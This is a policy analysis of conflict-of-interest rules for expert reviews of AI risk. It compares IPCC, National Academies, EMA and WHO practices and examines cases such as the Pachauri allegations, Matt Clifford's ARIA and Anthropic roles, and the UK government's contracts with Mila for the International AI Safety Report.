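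The UK government had to deal with such holdings in 2023, when the investor Ian Hogarth chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Munby (2023), the most senior civil servant at the department responsible, wrote that she had reviewed Hogarth's direct and indirect holdings in detail and was putting in place a mitigation for each one. She and Hogarth had signed a statement of the measures, but she declined to publish it because it was commercially sensitive, so the public could not check whether the measures were adequate.

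A researcher who left an AI company three years ago must disclose the job to the Academies. The IPCC excludes past interests that have expired and "cannot reasonably affect current behavior", though that wording should still cover a former employee who kept stock options or promised not to criticise the company. Under the IPCC's policy, someone waiting to hear about a job at the same company has a current interest, and surely so does someone with an offer in hand. The Academies' list includes neither situation.

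A reviewer may have a research grant from a donor who holds AI shares. Under the Academies' policy, the grant is not a conflict of interest, and need not be disclosed as a relationship, if the donor awarded it on merit and set no restrictions on the research or its publication. This exemption suits universities, but it doesn't account for the recipient's hope of a second grant. The IPCC's form requires authors to declare support from any organisation with an interest in the subject, with no exemption for merit. Disclosure would not show which way the grant might bias the recipient. A donor can profit from AI's growth and still fund research into its dangers, so a recipient who wanted to please that donor would not necessarily play down the risks.

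**Free computing credits** are a grant in kind, and the IPCC's form explicitly covers non-financial support such as equipment and facilities. At the Academies, whether they count as a conflict depends on the terms. Credits that came with a company's right to veto publication would not qualify for the merit exemption. Early access to an unreleased model raises the same problem and may be worth more to a researcher than the credits, because only the company can supply it.

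The director of a non-profit whose funding grows with concern about AI risk could gain from an alarming review, because it could bring in more donations and the director's salary may depend on them. The gain is real, but it depends on how donors respond, so it is probably not "direct and material" under paragraph 12 of the IPCC's policy. That policy would still require disclosure because the role is significant and relevant, and the Academies' policy would require it if the organisation has taken a public position on a central issue. This seems right, provided that reviews treat the director of an industry association in the same way.

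A professor who has argued for years that fears about AI are exaggerated would be embarrassed if a review found otherwise. Both policies treat this mainly as bias, and they treat a professor who has spent years warning of catastrophe the same way. The distinction between bias and a conflict of interest is less clear when the professor's view brings in speaking fees or grants, which the IPCC's form also covers.

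The usual remedy for conflicts of interest is to balance a committee with members who have different interests, but this fails when most of a field has the same stake. The Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies’ Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* objected that 10 of the 13 provisional members of an Academies committee on the need for monkeys and other primates in research had used animals in research. The Institute is an advocacy group with its own view, but it identified an interest that a list of financial ties would not show.

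### The Greenpeace campaigner and the renewables report

On 9 May 2011 the IPCC announced a special report on renewable energy with the headline claim that renewables could meet close to 80% of the world's energy supply by mid-century. On 14 June, the day the full report came out, *IPCC WG3 and the Greenpeace Karaoke* (2011), a post by Stephen McIntyre on his blog Climate Audit, traced the figure to one of 164 scenarios, in which renewables supplied 77% of energy in 2050. The scenario's first author, Sven Teske, was a Greenpeace employee and also a lead author of the chapter that assessed the scenarios. Greenpeace and a renewable energy trade body had jointly published a version of the study, with a preface by the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri.

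McIntyre wanted everyone in the responsible working group dismissed. The environmental writer Mark Lynas argued more carefully in The Scientist's *Debate over climate panel* (2011) that the appearance of a conflict is what matters, even if nobody proves one. Discover's *Climate Critics That Won't Muzzle Themselves* recounts that Lynas also asked how the case differed from one with an ExxonMobil employee as a lead author.

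In *Different views ensure IPCC balance*, the working group's co-chair, Edenhofer, denied that there was an unacceptable conflict. The German Aerospace Center had carried out the underlying study, and a peer-reviewed journal had published it. The chapter team, not any single author, had chosen it as one of four scenarios to examine in depth. He added that leading experts will inevitably assess some of their own work, and that the US National Academy of Sciences does not generally regard this as a conflict when the work is only part of the material under review. In his earlier reply in Climate Audit's *Responses from IPCC SRREN* (2011), he said that the German government had nominated Teske and that the IPCC deliberately recruits from campaign groups and business as well as universities.

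Some of the criticism was unfair. Carbon Brief's *IPCC SRREN report reveals legitimate issues with the organisation's communications* (2011) noted that Teske was one of nine lead authors on the chapter, alongside an employee of Jamaica's state oil company, and was not one of the summary's 42 authors. Carbon Brief found no evidence that Teske or Greenpeace had influenced the press release. But it agreed that the release gave undue prominence to one optimistic scenario and failed to mention the fall in energy use that the scenario assumed.

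Like Teske, two of the chapter's other lead authors were assessing their own work, since they had written the article that it cited for the whole set of 164 scenarios. Teske differed from them because his employer, Greenpeace, campaigned for the outcome that his scenario described. Greenpeace used the connection on the day of the announcement, when its *New IPCC report reveals* (2011) quoted him as both Greenpeace's renewable energy director and a lead author. A potential conflict is hard to deny under paragraph 11, which requires only an advantage to an organisation. Under paragraph 12, Teske would have needed to gain something himself, and nobody showed that he did.

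Lynas was therefore right that appearances count, but the IPCC's policy handles them through disclosure, and the IPCC had published every author's affiliation alongside the summary in May. Readers could not see whether Teske had helped to choose his own scenario for closer study. Lynas asked the IPCC about this, according to Climate Audit's *Lynas’ Questions* (2011), but Edenhofer's answer that the team had decided doesn't settle whether Teske took part. Teske could have recused himself from that one choice with little loss to the chapter, which had ten other authors. The working group had no procedure for this at the time. The IPCC had approved its policy only that May, and Edenhofer's group was still preparing interim guidelines.

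### The agency chair who joined Anthropic

Matt Clifford helped build the Frontier AI Taskforce and the Bletchley summit. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends British public money on high-risk science. In September 2026 he became managing director of international affairs at the AI developer Anthropic, dealing with governments outside North America, and planned to remain ARIA's chair. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that ARIA already had a commercial licence with Anthropic.

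Anthropic defended the arrangement when it became public on 2 September. Clifford would recuse himself from anything involving the company, and ARIA's executive would keep control of procurement and programme spending, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*.

Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the dual role "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made and how it would protect commercially valuable information. She also asked whether a conflict could ever be too significant to manage through recusal.

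Clifford decided on 6 September to step down, so that the new job would not distract from ARIA's work. The next day Liam Byrne, chair of a second committee, the Business and Trade Committee, sent six more questions in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). They included whether the department had considered how the arrangement would look and whether it would publish its assessment.

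The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied to Onwurah on 18 September. Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July, assessed actual and perceived conflicts, and in August agreed on recusal and safeguards for information. Clifford would stay until 6 November under tighter rules, including a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic, and ARIA would report every fortnight on the use of these rules. McDonald expressed confidence in the measures but had asked officials to look at strengthening the department's procedures. He didn't say when a conflict would be too serious for recusal, and he described the assessment but didn't attach it.

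Nobody alleged that Clifford had done anything improper. But recusal suited the job badly, because it works when a conflict affects only a few decisions, and Onwurah pointed out that much of ARIA's research involves AI. Under the transition rules, Clifford had to stand aside from any decision that could shape the wider AI sector in a way that disproportionately helped Anthropic. If he followed that rule conscientiously, he might have missed much of the agency's business. If the Academies' policy for report committees had applied, current employment at a company with such a stake would have disqualified him, unless the Academies could find nobody else suitable.

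The government knew about Clifford's planned move to Anthropic for about a month before the public did. Under the IPCC's definition, an interest of this kind begins no later than when someone applies for the job, but McDonald gave no date for Clifford's first discussions with the company.

### Would strict rules empty the panel?

Some argue that a review of frontier AI that excluded experts with conflicts of interest would have hardly any experts left, because few people understand the technology and many of them have worked for its developers or taken their money. Academies of science face the same problem in other fields. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, dated January 2026, notes that the most competent people often hold posts that look like conflicts, and that these posts may give them the insight a panel needs. The Partnership, a global network of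 academies, therefore rejects fixed standards and decides case by case, relying heavily on the academies that nominate the candidates.

The claim that there are hardly any experts without ties to companies looks too strong. Few members of the UN Panel work mainly for big technology firms, most writers of the International AI Safety Report work outside industry, and the UN had far more applicants than seats. But many of the applicants may have been unqualified, and academics can also own shares in companies, consult for them or receive grants from them. Without published declarations, outsiders can't count the experts who have no significant ties.

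Company staff have most of the scarce knowledge about unreleased models and companies' internal tests, but a review can use what they know without letting them write its findings. They can submit evidence, answer questions and comment on drafts, as 18 companies did in 2026. Excluding them as authors is harder when the review has to judge whether a company's internal test was any good, since that may take someone who has run such tests.

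Contrary to the argument, strict rules can also allow exceptions. The Academies may appoint an expert with a conflict if they cannot identify anyone else who has the specific expertise, is available and has no conflict. They must then post the conflict on their website and document it in the report. In exceptional cases, the IPCC can accept an author with an unresolved conflict if the author offers a "unique contribution" and the conflict is manageable. It must also disclose the conflict publicly. Under such rules, the appointing body has to show that suitable experts are scarce for each seat. Scarcity is a good reason to appoint a particular person, but it does not justify keeping that person's interests confidential.

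Morse and colleagues proposed barring everyone with current industry or government ties from the UN Panel's main committee. This would have had a greater drawback, because it would have excluded staff at government AI institutes, who are among the few people outside the companies to have tested frontier models before release.

Excluding people only for financial ties could also skew a panel's opinions. Researchers who think the risks are overstated may be more willing to work for AI companies, while those who think the risks are grave may prefer non-profits, whose staff can usually serve if they disclose their ties. If so, a panel without company ties would lean towards concern even though every member met the standard. Whoever selects the members would need to consider their published views as well as their finances, and recruit sceptics who don't work for the industry.

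## Declaring interests and acting on what is declared

Suppose again that a researcher helping to write a review owns shares in an AI company. She declares them, and someone else assesses whether they conflict with her particular task. If they do, she and the assessor agree how to manage the conflict, and the body in charge decides how much to publish. Any of these steps can fail even if the others go well. For example, she may fill in a detailed form that nobody with authority reads, or a sensible decision may be kept secret and so do nothing for public trust.

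Some ways of managing a conflict of interest are much more drastic than others. A researcher who owns shares in a company the review covers could sell them, or keep them and recuse herself from any passage or decision that touches the company. The chair could also move her to a chapter in which the company has no stake. If nobody else has her expertise, the review body can grant her a waiver to continue. If none of these options is adequate, it has to exclude her.

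The IPCC had no conflict of interest policy in 2009, when a newspaper attacked the panel's chair over his outside roles. It has since adopted one, and has published enough about the results to show where such a system has problems.

### The allegations against Rajendra Pachauri

On 20 December 2009 the Sunday Telegraph ran an article by Christopher Booker and Richard North alleging that Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, was "making a fortune from his links with 'carbon trading' companies", and that his outside payments "must run into millions of dollars". The IPCC paid Pachauri nothing. He earned his living as head of The Energy and Resources Institute (TERI), a non-profit research organisation, and also advised banks and sat on company boards.

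TERI asked the accountants KPMG to review Pachauri's finances from April 2008 to December 2009. According to Monbiot and Randerson, in *IPCC Head Pachauri’s Financial Dealings Spotless, Review Concludes*, KPMG found that the fees for his outside work went to TERI, not to him. TERI paid him a salary of £45,000 a year. Over the 21 months, he received at most about £2,200 from other sources: two Indian power commissions, articles, lectures, book royalties and awards. He also gave TERI a prize of 200,000 rupees that he could have kept.

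The newspaper took the article down and apologised in August 2010. It accepted that KPMG had not found "millions of dollars" and said it had never meant to suggest corruption. North called this a "non-apology" and insisted that the article's facts were correct. In *The Smearing of an Innocent man*, a column defending Pachauri, Monbiot (2010) replied that North had offered no evidence for the claim about millions.

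KPMG's finding refutes the allegation that Pachauri enriched himself, but it is narrower than some of his defenders suggested. In the summary that Texas Climate News reproduced, KPMG reported no evidence of "personal fiduciary benefits" that would have led to a conflict of interest. It based this on records it was given for the review, including the accounts of TERI, which had commissioned the work.

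Greg Abbott, then the attorney general of Texas, made a second allegation, about TERI's income, in a petition against US regulation of greenhouse gases. Abbott acknowledged that the consulting fees from Deutsche Bank, Credit Suisse and Yale University had gone to TERI, but argued that alarming IPCC findings would enrich both Pachauri and "the entities that employ him". The US Environmental Protection Agency rejected the petition in July 2010. Nobody showed that the fees had affected any IPCC report. But under the definition the IPCC adopted in 2011, an unfair advantage to an organisation can be enough for a conflict of interest, so somebody should at least have assessed TERI's income from these clients.

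Pachauri answered questions about this in New York on 30 August 2010. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on Review of Procedures* (2010), he said he had clearly disclosed his seat on the board of a company connected to the Indian government, and that "every penny" of his fees for attending had gone to non-profits. He agreed that the IPCC needed a policy on conflicts and disclosure, but did not want it to exclude industry. Chris Field, who co-chaired one of the IPCC's working groups, confirmed that Pachauri had released extensive information about his roles.

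The IPCC lacked an assessment by anyone other than Pachauri and his institute. Publicly establishing where the money had gone took eight months and required a firm of accountants.

### From the recommendation to the rules

In March 2010 the IPCC and the UN Secretary-General commissioned the InterAcademy Council, which represented the world's science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The immediate reason was the 2007 report's erroneous claim that Himalayan glaciers would melt by 2035. The review did not examine the finances of Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chair. Its report, published on 30 August, called for a "rigorous conflict-of-interest policy" for the IPCC's leaders and for all authors, review editors and staff responsible for content. It also recommended limiting the chair to a single assessment. Harold Shapiro, who chaired the review committee, said this proposal was not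 a judgement of the current leaders, according to the United Nations.

A task group of government representatives then drafted the policy. Its background paper, the IPCC's *Task Group on Conflict of Interest Policy* (2011), surveyed what other scientific bodies did and found that formal policies were still uncommon in international assessments. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, for example, had none. Some governments complained that the first draft was too weak and others that it was too elaborate. Most wanted disclosure to be compulsory, so the task group dropped an option to make it voluntary.

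Before the IPCC adopted its final policy, two of its working groups had very different interim rules. Working Group I, which covers the physical science, treated a lead author's seat on the board of an advocacy group as a conflict of interest. Working Group II, which covers impacts, was so worried about confidentiality that it asked authors to disclose their interests in a private discussion rather than on a form. The final policy requires everyone to fill in a form, but it does not always count a seat on an advocacy group's board as a conflict.

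The most important change came late and concerned who would judge the IPCC's leaders. The task group had proposed five experts on conflicts of interest, appointed by the IPCC's parent organisations, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, which would have given the experts some independence from the IPCC. Governments adopted the policy in Abu Dhabi in May 2011 without deciding who would do the judging. In Kampala that November, they gave the job to a committee of the elected members of the IPCC's Executive Committee and two lawyers from the parent organisations (IPCC, 2011). There were 13 elected members at the time, so insiders had a large majority. A separate group of three outside experts could advise the committee but not make decisions, and the current procedures no longer mention this group.

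Members of the committee may not judge their own cases, but they still judge those of close colleagues and sometimes rivals. Before the 2015 leadership elections, the committee had to agree that members standing for a post should not review their opponents' forms. Its chair, Hoesung Lee, handed over to a deputy for the period and was later elected chair of the IPCC.

The IPCC amended the policy in October 2014, October 2016 and August 2024. The amendments mostly dealt with the disclosure form and did not change the definition of a conflict of interest.

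### Who files, who judges and who can see

Under the IPCC's current procedures, people file a form before they take up a role and report any changes every year. Who judges the form depends on the role. (The Bureau is the IPCC's elected leadership, each working group has a smaller bureau of its own, and technical support units are the offices that help the working groups to produce reports.)

| Who files | Who judges | Where they can appeal |
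| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates for the Bureau, and its members | The Conflict of Interest Committee | The Bureau |
| Lead authors and review editors | Their working group's bureau | The Conflict of Interest Committee |
| Staff of technical support units | Usually their working group's bureau | The procedures name no route |

The judges must talk to the person concerned and look for a way to resolve the conflict, such as having the person sell an investment or recuse themselves. If the conflict cannot be resolved, a candidate for the leadership cannot stand, and an author can stay only under the exception for a "unique contribution". Anyone who appeals must follow the original decision until the appeal is over.

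The IPCC's policy does not cover contributing authors, who supply material on request, because the task group thought they had no decisive role in the drafting. It also does not cover the government delegates who approve the summary for policymakers. These delegates have the most power over the most widely read part of a report but file no declaration of interests with the IPCC, though their main interest, that of their government, is obvious.

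All the forms and the records of what the judges discussed and decided are confidential. The IPCC's secretariat keeps them for five years after the end of the assessment cycle and then destroys them. The last complete cycle ended in 2023, so its forms should be gone by the end of 2028. The public learns of an author's conflict only when the committee lets the author continue despite it. If the author resolves a conflict by recusal, readers of the chapter will not find out that there was one, or which passages the author stayed away from.

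Destroying the forms protects authors' privacy, but it can also hurt them. If a newspaper accused an author in 2030 of having hidden a consultancy in 2021, she could no longer point to the IPCC's copy of her form to show that she had declared it.

### Full compliance and no conflicts

The IPCC (2016) described the committee's first ten meetings. By June 2012 every member of the Bureau and of its sister body for emissions inventories had filed a form, and the committee recorded "100% compliance". In March 2013 it reviewed all 45 forms and found no conflict of interest. It asked one member for more detail and concluded a few months later that this member had no conflict either. Before the elections of October 2015 it received 87 forms from candidates. It resolved a few issues before the votes and again reported no conflicts. In the most recent review, in February 2026, the committee found all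 46 forms in order, according to the IPCC (2026), and the working groups' annual reports on their authors raised no conflicts.

This could mean that the IPCC's leaders have few troubling interests, which is quite plausible for people who mostly work at universities and public institutes. But the committee's members did not find the forms very informative. They complained about this at the June 2012 meeting where full compliance was welcomed. In June 2015 they expressed "great concern" that most candidates had answered "No" to all three questions. The committee's chair wrote to governments, and the secretariat later wrote to the candidates directly. Many then supplied more information, but the committee still had to read some candidates' CVs to check whether "No" was a reasonable answer. The account concedes that the committee had been judging conflicts on "very limited information".

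The design of the form explains part of the problem. Candidates had to list only interests that were "significant and relevant", and sums under $10,000 would not usually count. Candidates therefore did most of the assessing before the assessors saw anything, and someone who sincerely thought a consultancy was irrelevant could answer "No" without breaking any rule. In 2011 the task group had discussed the alternative, which is for a body to demand a full list of assets and decide for itself what matters. This is more invasive and much more work, and few bodies do it.

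The current form has nine headings instead of three questions. It asks about investments, patents, research support, expert testimony, speaking fees and who pays for travel, and it requires a CV. These changes address the committee's complaint fairly well, because specific questions are harder to dismiss than general ones.

"No conflict" may also mean that any conflicts had been resolved by the time the committee reported. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, has referred to "management letters" for prospective authors, which would be unnecessary if none of them had conflicts to manage. If the working groups resolve conflicts in this way and then report that none exist, the figures understate how many conflicts the system handles. Publishing the number of recusals, without names, would clear this up while protecting everyone's privacy.

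The committee worried most about ties to governments. It advised its members to keep their distance from their countries' delegations to the UN climate negotiations. It also had the secretariat seat the IPCC's leaders apart from their national delegations when governments approved reports. One co-chair had to revise her form to explain her role as a negotiator. The committee found no conflict but advised her not to negotiate on topics she handled for the IPCC. The concern about government ties was sensible, given that Crippa and Bayer later found a sign that authors favoured comments from their home governments.

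Fifteen years after the IPCC adopted the policy, some of its leaders are still unhappy with how it works. In comments the IPCC (2026) compiled for a March session in Bangkok, two members of the Bureau called the process "opaque" about what happens after someone declares an interest. Two wanted consistent rules because the working groups differed so much in their practices that they treated people unequally.

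They also disagreed about timing. Vautard and Sonia Seneviratne wanted experts to file forms when governments nominate them, because discovering a conflict after choosing a team of authors disrupts the whole team. Other members objected that this would mean thousands of forms and could deter experts from developing countries, who already find it hard to take part. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, thought that early filing would make exclusion the only remedy, whereas later filing would allow other remedies. Vautard answered that candidates who file early can explain what they would give up if selected. Some of the objectors suggested putting clear guidance in the call for nominations. This looks like a good compromise, since people with an obvious problem could then deal with it or not apply.

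At the IPCC's session in Bangkok, many governments named conflicts of interest as a priority, and the IPCC's legal officer thought an amendment would be the effective way to deal with them, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks. But the governments could not agree on how to run a wider review of the IPCC's procedures and put it off to future sessions.

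### Two more open models

The European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the European Union, publishes a searchable list of its experts with each one's CV and declaration of interests. Experts renew their declarations every year. The agency restricts an expert's role according to whether they have direct interests in the industry, such as a job or shares, indirect interests, such as having worked on a company's trial, or none. A patient group that distrusts a decision can look up the people who advised on it.

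Acting on declared interests works well for medicines partly because the interests are easy to match to the task. A committee considers a named product from a named company, and an expert with ties to that company can sit out one agenda item. In a review of general-purpose AI, a handful of companies come up in nearly every chapter. Declarations would be as easy to publish, but an expert with ties to one of those companies would have to sit out much more of the work.

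The World Health Organization (WHO) involves the public earlier. Before experts meet to give it technical advice, it posts the names and short biographies of the people it is considering and invites comments, as it did in 2021 for its advisory group on the origins of pathogens. The experts' declarations go to WHO's staff, but a reader who knows of a consultancy that an expert forgot to mention can write in while there is still time to act on it. At the IPCC, only the committee and the working groups' bureaux can notice a wrong answer.

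WHO's rules also went further than the IPCC's in managing interests, at least as the IPCC's task group described them in 2011. WHO staff could let an expert take part fully with public disclosure of the interest, or exclude the expert from some or all of the work. In general, a group's chair could have no declared interests, and no more than half of its members could have them. Experts had to list every connection with the tobacco industry over the previous four years, whether or not they thought it relevant. WHO kept declarations for at least ten years.

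The cap of one half would be useful in AI reviews. It allows a review to include the people with industry ties that it needs, but prevents them from becoming a majority by accident as reasonable exceptions add up. To enforce it, the organisers would have to count interests, which they can do without publishing the declaration forms.

### Does disclosure work?

The people who run a review can use a declaration of interests to decide who should do what, and readers can use it to decide how much to trust the result. Most of the experimental evidence is about how declarations affect readers' trust, and it is discouraging.

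The best-known experiment is by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They paid students at Carnegie Mellon University to estimate the value of coins in six jars, with more pay for greater accuracy. These estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, examined the jars closely and suggested values to the estimators. Some advisers earned more when their estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when their estimator guessed high, which gave them a conflict of interest. The researchers told only some of the estimators paired with these conflicted advisers how their adviser was paid.

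| | Average advice | Average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser paid for accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| Conflict, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| Conflict, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Advisers with a conflict suggested higher values, and they went another $4 higher when they knew that the estimator had been warned of the conflict. Estimators who were warned discounted the advice by roughly $2.70 more, which was too little to offset the increase. Disclosure therefore left the advisers better off and the estimators, whom it was supposed to protect, worse off.

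Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. An adviser may exaggerate to offset the discount she expects listeners to apply to her advice. She may also feel that disclosure gives her moral licence to exaggerate, because the listener has been warned.

The advisers in the experiment were anonymous students who would never meet their estimators again, whereas a commissioned review's authors have reputations, co-authors who can object and outside reviewers who comment on drafts. The advisers also could not get rid of their conflict, and nobody could remove them. An author who has to declare her shares to someone who can take her off a chapter has a reason to sell them first. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using disclosure as a substitute for managing conflicts, but weak evidence against using it as the first step. The moral licence is still a worry for any review that only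 prints a list of interests.

A larger and more realistic trial tested whether expert readers use disclosures. For *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (BMJ, 2019), John, Loewenstein and colleagues worked with the Annals of Emergency Medicine. Between 2014 and 2018, they randomly assigned the journal's peer reviewers to receive manuscripts with or without the authors' full disclosures. The trial covered 838 reviewers and 1,480 real submissions.

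Showing reviewers the authors' disclosures made no detectable difference to how they rated manuscripts in the trial. On a five-point scale of overall quality, the average rating was 2.74 from reviewers who saw the disclosures and 2.70 from those who did not. For manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with the disclosures and 2.85 without. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from a drop of 0.05 points to a rise of 0.26, which rules out all but a tiny drop in ratings. Seven ratings of more specific qualities also showed no effect.

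Reviewers might have been right not to change their scores if the manuscripts with conflicts of interest were as sound as they looked. The trial can't rule this out, because nobody knew the true quality of each manuscript. But if trained reviewers who have the full manuscript don't adjust for a conflict, a busy official who reads the summary of an AI review is unlikely to adjust for one either.

### An unusually full disclosure

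In July 2026 the US research organisation RAND published *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for protecting AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse. It makes recommendations and is not a commissioned review, but its disclosure statement is a good model for one.

Three of the 12 authors work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI systems for their developers and for governments. Two of them co-founded it and hold equity. The statement reports this and lists the recommendations that could expand the market for Irregular's services, such as standards for red-teaming (staged attacks that look for weaknesses) and protocols for auditing AI companies. It also discloses that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the paper. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents,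 and the statement identifies the chapter whose recommendations match that product.

The paper ranks specifications for red-teaming second among the most cost-effective priorities and auditing protocols seventh for importance. The rankings came from more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts whom the researchers consulted, so they don't simply reflect the authors' preferences. But readers who know that Irregular helped to design the exercise can check how the questions were put, which they would not have known to do from a list of employers alone.

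The statement covers four authors and gives no reason for leaving out the other eight. One of the eight works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells cybersecurity products and might also benefit if companies spent more on AI security. The paper gives her affiliation on its first page, so the tie is not hidden, and it is not evidence of bias. Still, the statement would have been complete with a sentence confirming that the other eight had nothing further to declare.

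RAND gave the full statement to the paper's peer reviewers, who had to disclose their own ties and had no financial interest in the outcome. Gekker and colleagues justify this by saying that research shows telling reviewers about authors' conflicts "sharpens their scrutiny of methodology and conclusions". They cite no study there, and the BMJ trial suggests otherwise, or at least that any sharper scrutiny does not show up in reviewers' ratings.

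RAND's procedure may still be better than the argument for it suggests. The journal's reviewers received a standard form and reviewed as usual, whereas RAND's had to answer whether the method could have systematically favoured the authors with conflicts and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. A reviewer who has to answer these questions can hardly ignore the disclosure. No trial seems to have tested this version, but an AI review could easily do so by giving the questions to a random half of its outside reviewers and comparing the two groups' comments.

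### Privacy, harassment and recruitment

The case for confidential declarations is that experts have a right to some privacy, that hostile readers will exploit whatever they find, and that good people will decline to serve if they must publish their finances. IPCC authors are volunteers, and the task group rejected rules written for salaried international staff partly because such rules might deter them.

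Harassment is a real risk, and Pachauri's case shows how bad it can get. Hundreds of blogs repeated the claims about his income, and some critics kept repeating them after the newspaper had apologised. But confidentiality did not protect him. The original article stressed that none of the bodies he worked for published his salary or fees, and offered a guess of millions instead. The detailed figures did not convince everyone, but they got him an apology. Publication gives hostile readers more material, and it also gives the expert and everyone else something to answer them with. It is hard to say which effect is generally larger.

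The argument about recruitment rests mostly on prediction. The European Medicines Agency publishes every expert's declaration and still finds experts, though this doesn't show who stayed away. The objections at the IPCC in 2026 were about having to file early, which is a burden even when the form stays confidential. Organisers worried about losing people could ask those who decline for their reasons and publish the totals.

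Organisers can avoid much of the conflict between privacy and publication by collecting more detail than they publish. The people assessing a conflict may need to know the size of a shareholding, a spouse's employer or the terms of a contract. Readers mostly need to know which organisations an author has ties to, what kind of ties they are, which parts of the review they could affect and what the organisers did about them. The Royal Society in London once tried letting the public see declarations by appointment instead, but this deters casual readers more than determined opponents. The RAND statement discloses that two authors own part of Irregular but not the size or value of their stakes, and readers probably do not need the exact figures to know which recommendations to check.

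## What AI risk reviews have disclosed about their contributors

RAND published more about the ties of four authors than either of the main AI reviews does about its contributors in its public list. Both reviews name contributors and say where they work, which is useful because a job is usually a person's largest interest. But neither list systematically covers shares, grants or consulting, which appear only if a biography mentions them.

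### Affiliations in the International AI Safety Report

The 2026 edition lists contributors' affiliations, which partly keeps the UK government's promise of transparency about their interests. The secretariat may also have collected declarations privately, as the IPCC does, but readers cannot tell from the edition's account of its process what the secretariat asked or what it did with the answers.

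An affiliation is most informative for company staff, because it shows their main tie, and much less so for academics. A professor who advises an AI company one day a week looks the same on the list as one who has never taken a company's money.

The chair, Yoshua Bengio, is the easiest contributor to examine because public bodies must publish notices when they award large contracts. These notices and a few answers in Parliament show a good deal about his ties, but not how anyone assessed them.

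### The contracts with Mila

Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, has had two UK government contracts for work on the report. Officials recorded the first, worth £200,000, in an August 2024 notice. They received one tender and held no competition, on the grounds that only Mila could supply the services "owing to technical reasons", which they did not describe. The contract was for an interim publication and a final report, but the parties entered into it on 16 August, three months after the interim report had come out, so they may have been formalising work Mila had already done.

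The second contract was more than three times as large, and officials explained it better. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced a direct award of £720,000 in its notice *International Resource* (2025), dated 23 April. Mila would find, employ and pay the people needed for the 2026 edition, from technical specialists to write content to designers and proofreaders.

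DSIT's first reason for hiring the writers through Mila, the chair's own institute, was "the unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair of the Report". A minister had appointed him directly and agreed to extend his term by 12 months. The writers had to be accountable to him, and hiring them through his institute would link them to him directly. The second reason was expertise, since Mila has the largest concentration of academic researchers in deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems.

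The same notice sets out the chair's powers for the 2026 edition, which include deciding the final scope, choosing the writers and senior advisers, and managing the drafting. The government's organisational rules of February 2024 covered only the first report, so the notice is some public evidence that the arrangement continued, though few readers of the report would look for it on a procurement website.

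Accountability to the chair is a good reason for the award, because a chair who answers for the text needs writers who will follow his instructions. But DSIT went too far in claiming that no other organisation could have provided that accountability. A university could have employed the writers under a contract that put Bengio in charge of their work, though this would have been clumsier and might well have cost more.

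The first reason is also awkward because the chair's closeness to the supplier, which justified skipping a competition, is the interest that anyone checking for conflicts would need to examine.

Mila received money because its founder, Bengio, chaired the report. Under the IPCC's definition, an unfair advantage to an organisation can be enough for a conflict of interest, and whether this advantage was unfair depends on whether another supplier could have done the work. The notice does not tie the payment to the report's findings. Mila had a reason to want the series to continue with Bengio as chair, but that is not a reason to want the risks to look large or small. The contract probably matters more for independence from the host government, because a chair whose institute might need a renewal has some reason not to annoy the department that pays.

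In its April notice, DSIT confirmed that officials had prepared or revised a conflicts assessment. Kahl (2026) reports in *One Expert, Many Seats*, an essay in the newsletter Governing Silence, that a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish the assessment or a summary of it. A minister replied that the Procurement Act 2023 requires only confirmation that officials have done an assessment, and that the government had given this. The minister did not say whether the government would publish a summary.

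As Kahl points out, a confidential assessment is not a missing one. Officials may have looked hard at the relationship and agreed sensible safeguards. The trouble is that a "Yes" would look the same if they had spent ten minutes on it. (These forms are not always reliable on simpler matters. Officials recorded Mila as a small or medium-sized enterprise in 2024 and as neither in 2025.)

DSIT disclosed even less in the award notice of 19 May. It entered "N/A" under the heading for people and organisations connected to the supplier, and did not mention Bengio. The heading may have a narrow legal meaning, so the entry isn't necessarily wrong. But someone who found only this notice would not learn that the supplier's founder chairs the report.

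DSIT could easily publish a summary. The price, the supplier and the reasons for the award are already public, so there is little commercial information left to protect. Two paragraphs would be enough to explain which relationships officials considered and what they did about them.

### One expert in many posts

Bengio has several other roles in AI policy. The table draws mainly on Kahl's list.

| Role | What it involves |
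| --- | --- |
| Chair, International AI Safety Report | Sets the scope and chooses the writers and senior advisers |
| Co-chair, UN Panel, since March 2026 | Helps to lead the 40 members |
| Member, scientific panel under the EU's AI Act | Advises the EU on advanced AI |
| Chair of the group advising the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Advises a government institute |
| Adviser to the UK's Alignment Project, since July 2025 | Helps to guide the direction of a research fund |
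| Founder and co-president, LawZero | Leads a non-profit that the Alignment Project funds |

Kahl found no record that the first role was renewed after 31 March 2026. None of the roles is secret, and each makes sense on its own, since governments have good reason to want a distinguished scientist's advice.

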